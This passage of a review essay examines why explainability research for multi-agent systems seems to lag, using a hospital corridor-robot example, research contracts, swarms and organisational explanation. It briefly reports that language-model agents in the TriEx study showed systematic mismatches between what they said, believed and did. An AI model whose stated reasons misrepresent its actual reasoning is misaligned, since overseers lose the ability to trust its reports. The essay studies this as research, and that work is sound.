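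Researchers may already have done some work on a gap in this list. Woodgate and colleagues cite at least nine earlier projects on interactive explanation alone, many of which use arguments or dialogue. They want researchers to extend such work to varying numbers of participants, including programs.

### Two contracts

*Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods* proposes that researchers state six things, together called the research contract, before they develop a method. The table shows how someone studying the corridor might fill in the contract.

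| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Explanandum | Why B yielded |
| Stakeholder | The dispatcher |
| Intervention unit | A's load, which the researcher changes to test the explanation |
| Evaluation bounds | After ten seconds' reading, the dispatcher correctly predicts at least 8 of the next 10 meetings |
| Adversarial context | Another company's robots may lie about their loads |
| Auditability | An inspector can recheck any explanation for 30 days |

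A second contract, the agent contract, states what the agents must, may and must not do, what counts as a violation, and who is responsible for it. Suppose it forbids robots from stopping in the corridor for more than 30 seconds. A's two-minute stop is then a violation, and the contract supplies the foil for a contrastive question: why did A stop for two minutes rather than keep moving?

The research contract would make studies easier to compare, though a researcher could still set a bound so loose that any explanation would meet it. The agent contract has a more basic limit, which is that the linen could be late every morning even if every robot kept to the contract, and there would be no violation to explain. In an open system, the robots' owners would also have to agree on a contract first.

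### One learner and one human reader

The best-supported reason for the lag is that researchers defined explainability around a single program and a human user. In their 2019 taxonomy, Rosenfeld and Richardson ask why a system needs explanations, who they are for, what kinds exist, when to present them and how to evaluate them. They define explainability as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic, and write an explanation as

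𝔼 = 𝕀(*L*(*R* × *F*, *T*)).

Here *L* is a learning algorithm, *R* its training records, *F* the features of each record and *T* what it learns to predict. The function 𝕀 turns the algorithm's logic into something readable, and 𝔼 is what the user understands from it.

This definition suits a program that reads X-rays. In the corridor, though, B's choice depends on A, and the formula could include A only as one more feature of B's surroundings. Under this definition, a message that helps A understand B isn't an explanation.

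Other work followed the same pattern. Čyras and colleagues complained in 2020 that most general overviews focused on machine learning and neglected symbolic reasoning, the source of most methods for explaining agents. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 46% of the papers applied their methods to images. The law also directed attention to explanations for people. The GDPR gives rights to people, not programs, and Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that it may have contributed to the growth they observed.

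### No agreed measure

Researchers have also lacked a common way to judge explanations. Rosenfeld and Richardson proposed giving a system a grade from 0 to 1 for each of its goals, such as accuracy, faithfulness and the user's performance. Each goal has an importance, and these add up to 1. The system's overall utility is the product

∏<sub>n</sub> (*Imp*<sub>n</sub> × *Grade*<sub>n</sub>).

This formula doesn't work as they intended, because multiplying the terms makes the importances cancel out of any comparison between systems. Suppose accuracy has an importance of 0.9 and the user's understanding 0.1. One system has grades of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for understanding, and another has 0.5 and 0.9. The first scores (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0405. The second scores (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.1 × 0.9), which is also 0.0405, although it is much worse on accuracy, the more important goal. Adding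 the terms instead would give the first system 0.86 and the second 0.54.

People who use explanations at work also struggle to evaluate them. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Almost a quarter either had not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

But unclear goals can't fully explain the shortage of multi-agent research, since research on single models produced hundreds of papers without settling its own goals. Unclear goals make results hard to compare and build on, but having a shared test seems to matter more for attracting research. After one such test, Who&When, appeared in 2025, several teams soon competed to find the faulty agent in the same logs, even though experts still disagree about what counts as a fault.

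### Agents that differ in design

Methods for one kind of agent often don't work for another. Čyras and colleagues give the example of four agents that keep the delay on a video-streaming network below 25 milliseconds. Each would need a different kind of explanation:

| Agent | Its task | What would explain its output |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, which learned from data | Forecast the delay 20 minutes ahead | The measurements that most affected the forecast |
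| Rule-based agent | Find the cause, such as a congested port | The facts and rules that led to it |
| Constraint solver | Find another route | If there is none, the requirements that conflict and one to relax |
| Planner | Work out the steps for the change | Why this plan is better than the alternatives |

An engineer would also want one account of the whole decision, but the four aren't simple to combine. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes a similar problem for systems that combine fixed rules with a language model. An auditor might ask why a step happened when it did, what evidence the model considered, and whether the result obeyed the rules. No single technique answers all three questions. The record of steps is faithful by construction, but the model's stated reasons may not be, so the paper proposes labelling each part of an explanation with how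 faithful it is.

Developers of multi-agent systems recognise this obstacle. In *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues describe a 2025 workshop session where participants voted on the field's main challenges. Explainability came second with seven votes, one fewer than modelling the environment. Participants framed it as a question about systems whose agents differ from one another. Only people who chose to attend could vote, so the result shows the priorities of one small community.

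Their favourite solution, which they rated high in impact and low in effort, was for agents to exchange text that software can summarise for different readers. Language-model agents already exchange text regardless of who built them, so differences in design are less of an obstacle. However, the text may not accurately reflect the agents' reasoning. *TriEx* (2026), a framework for studying language-model agents in strategic games, found systematic mismatches between what agents said, believed and did.

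### The price of studying groups

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, especially when the people have to decide together. Comparing two explanations with 30 readers for each takes 60 people. If committees of five make the decisions, each committee provides only one result, so the same comparison takes 300 people, and all five members of a committee have to be available at once.

Researchers don't always need to recruit a whole group. In the cereal experiment by Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, each participant played one of 29 voters, and the researchers didn't have to recruit the other 28. That design works for a vote, where people act separately, but researchers can't use it to study how colleagues discuss an explanation or whether one persuades the rest to reject it.

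Researchers have seldom tested explanations between agents, with a few exceptions including Raymond's thesis and the tests of AgenTracer. Cost doesn't explain this, because those experiments need no volunteers. The first cause fits better, since someone who thinks of explanations as being for people is unlikely to measure what they do for a program.

### Groups and their members' motives

Good explanations of each agent's behaviour may not explain the behaviour of the group. In *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues describe an organisation whose productivity falls. Some operators have put off a task and a manager has followed a new procedure, but nobody intended productivity to fall.

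People explain a group's actions differently depending on the kind of group. Shoppers in a department store are an aggregate group because they share a label but no plan, and people tend to explain their actions by circumstances, such as a sale. Friends who go shopping together are a jointly acting group, and people instead cite their shared intention, such as wanting to meet.

Software that confused the two might tell the nurse that the linen robots are holding back to help the laboratory, when each is only following its own right-of-way rule. It might also blame circumstances for a delay that a committee had deliberately approved. A robot fleet is hard to classify because its designers may have had a common plan that is not represented in any of the robots.

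Facts about individuals can explain a group outcome. The twenty drivers who all took the new lane wanted only to save time, and that motive, together with the way traffic slows each road, fully explains why their trips grew longer. The drivers' individual accounts leave out their effect on one another. A researcher can add this effect with a model of the whole system, though the number of joint actions to consider grows very quickly with the number of agents.

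### Explaining an organisation

Yan and colleagues say that they found no study that directly addresses how to explain organisations of agents. They suggest describing an organisation by four facets, each of which could account for the late linen:

- **Purpose** is what the organisation is for. The hospital may value fast test results more than punctual linen.
- **Structure** is its roles and groups. Perhaps only two robots have the role of linen carrier.
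- **Function** is how it plans and allocates work. The scheduler may send linen and samples out at the same time.
- **Regulation** is its norms and penalties. Samples go first in the corridor.

These explanations point to different remedies, such as buying another linen robot or changing the timetable. Each facet can also take three forms: what the hospital required, what the designers specified and what is happening now. If the specification assigns four robots to linen but two are broken, the problem is in the current structure rather than the specified one.

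Who can give such an explanation depends on what the agents know about their organisation. Yan and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Organisation | What the agents know | Who can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent, such as an ant colony | Nothing about the organisation | An outside observer |
| Agent-centred | Each has its own partial picture of how they cooperate | Observers and the agents, whose accounts may conflict |
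| Designed | They follow a plan in their code but can't reason about it | Observers and the designer |
| Organisation-centred | They can read the specification and reason about it | Observers, the designer and the agents |

The fourth offers the fullest explanations because anyone can compare the specification with what is happening. Yan and colleagues propose these ideas but haven't built or tested a system that uses them.

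### The problem of swarms

Swarms are the hardest of the four to explain, because no single member holds the explanation for the group's decision. In an invented example, delivery robots can take a short corridor (one minute each way) or a long one (three minutes). Each robot marks the near end of a corridor whenever it enters or comes out, and robots prefer the corridor with more marks.

Two robots set out together, one down a short corridor and the other down a long one. The robot in the short corridor returns after two minutes, so that corridor has two marks, while the long corridor has only one until the other robot returns in the sixth minute. A third robot that leaves in the third minute therefore takes the short corridor and adds another mark, and soon all the robots use it.

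An observer might explain this by saying that the swarm looks for the shortest route. That fits everything the robots have done, but none of them has measured or compared the corridors. The explanation also leads to a wrong prediction. If builders had closed the short corridor for the first week, marks would have built up in the long one, and the robots would have kept using it after the short one reopened.

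The observer could discover this only by changing the conditions, for example by erasing the marks. Records of the robots' routes wouldn't be enough, and questioning the robots would reveal only that each followed the marks. Yan and colleagues suggest that engineers might explain an organisation in terms of its own beliefs, desires and intentions, much as they explain a BDI agent. That could work for a committee or a fleet with a written plan, but for this swarm it would lead to the same mistake the observer made.

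### Neglected or scattered?

Much of the relevant research isn't labelled as explainability. Anjomshoae and colleagues list no search phrases about voting, bargaining or argumentation, and their start date of 2008 excludes the home-improvement agents of Parsons and colleagues. Woodgate and colleagues' search terms don't include "justification" or "accountability". Čyras and colleagues describe the election justifications of Boixel and Endriss, but classify them as decision theory.

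*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) shows how easily a search can miss such work. Its title mentions moral agreements, norms and argumentation, but the paper includes a method for explaining a joint decision. The software finds an argument for the decision and shows that accepted arguments defend that argument against every objection. Yan and colleagues mention another example, research on accountability in which agents must account for what went wrong so that the system can recover.

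The totals can't show whether multi-agent research has lagged, because 62, 617 and 2,381 count different things. A fairer test would compare the share of papers that deal with explanation in multi-agent and single-model research. The search would have to include words such as "justify", "argue" and "account for", and someone would then have to remove the many papers that use them in other senses.

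Research output has also grown since 2024, mostly because developers now build teams of language-model agents and need to know why they fail. The growth includes work on explanations between programs. *Let's Talk This Out* (November 2026) concerns systems whose components each guarantee a result as long as certain assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the components use that failure to start negotiating a new one. In the corridor, A might promise the samples within ten minutes, assuming nobody is in its way. If B is blocking the corridor, A can name the broken assumption, and the two can agree on when B will move. A has then explained to B what to change, a type of explanation that Čyras and colleagues considered the least explored in 2020.

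Calling the field "under-explored" is therefore too broad. Researchers have done a good deal of work on justifying votes, arguing over conflicting claims, proving that planned routes are safe and tracing failures to individual agents. Their work is scattered among communities that use different terms and publish in different places, so a researcher who wants robots to justify a right-of-way decision may never come across the work on elections.

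Research on other parts of the subject really is scarce. Few researchers have measured whether an agent does its job better after another agent explains itself, and fewer have studied groups of people who receive an explanation and must agree on a response. Most work on explaining organisations and swarms still consists of proposals. Few studies follow the same agents and people over months.
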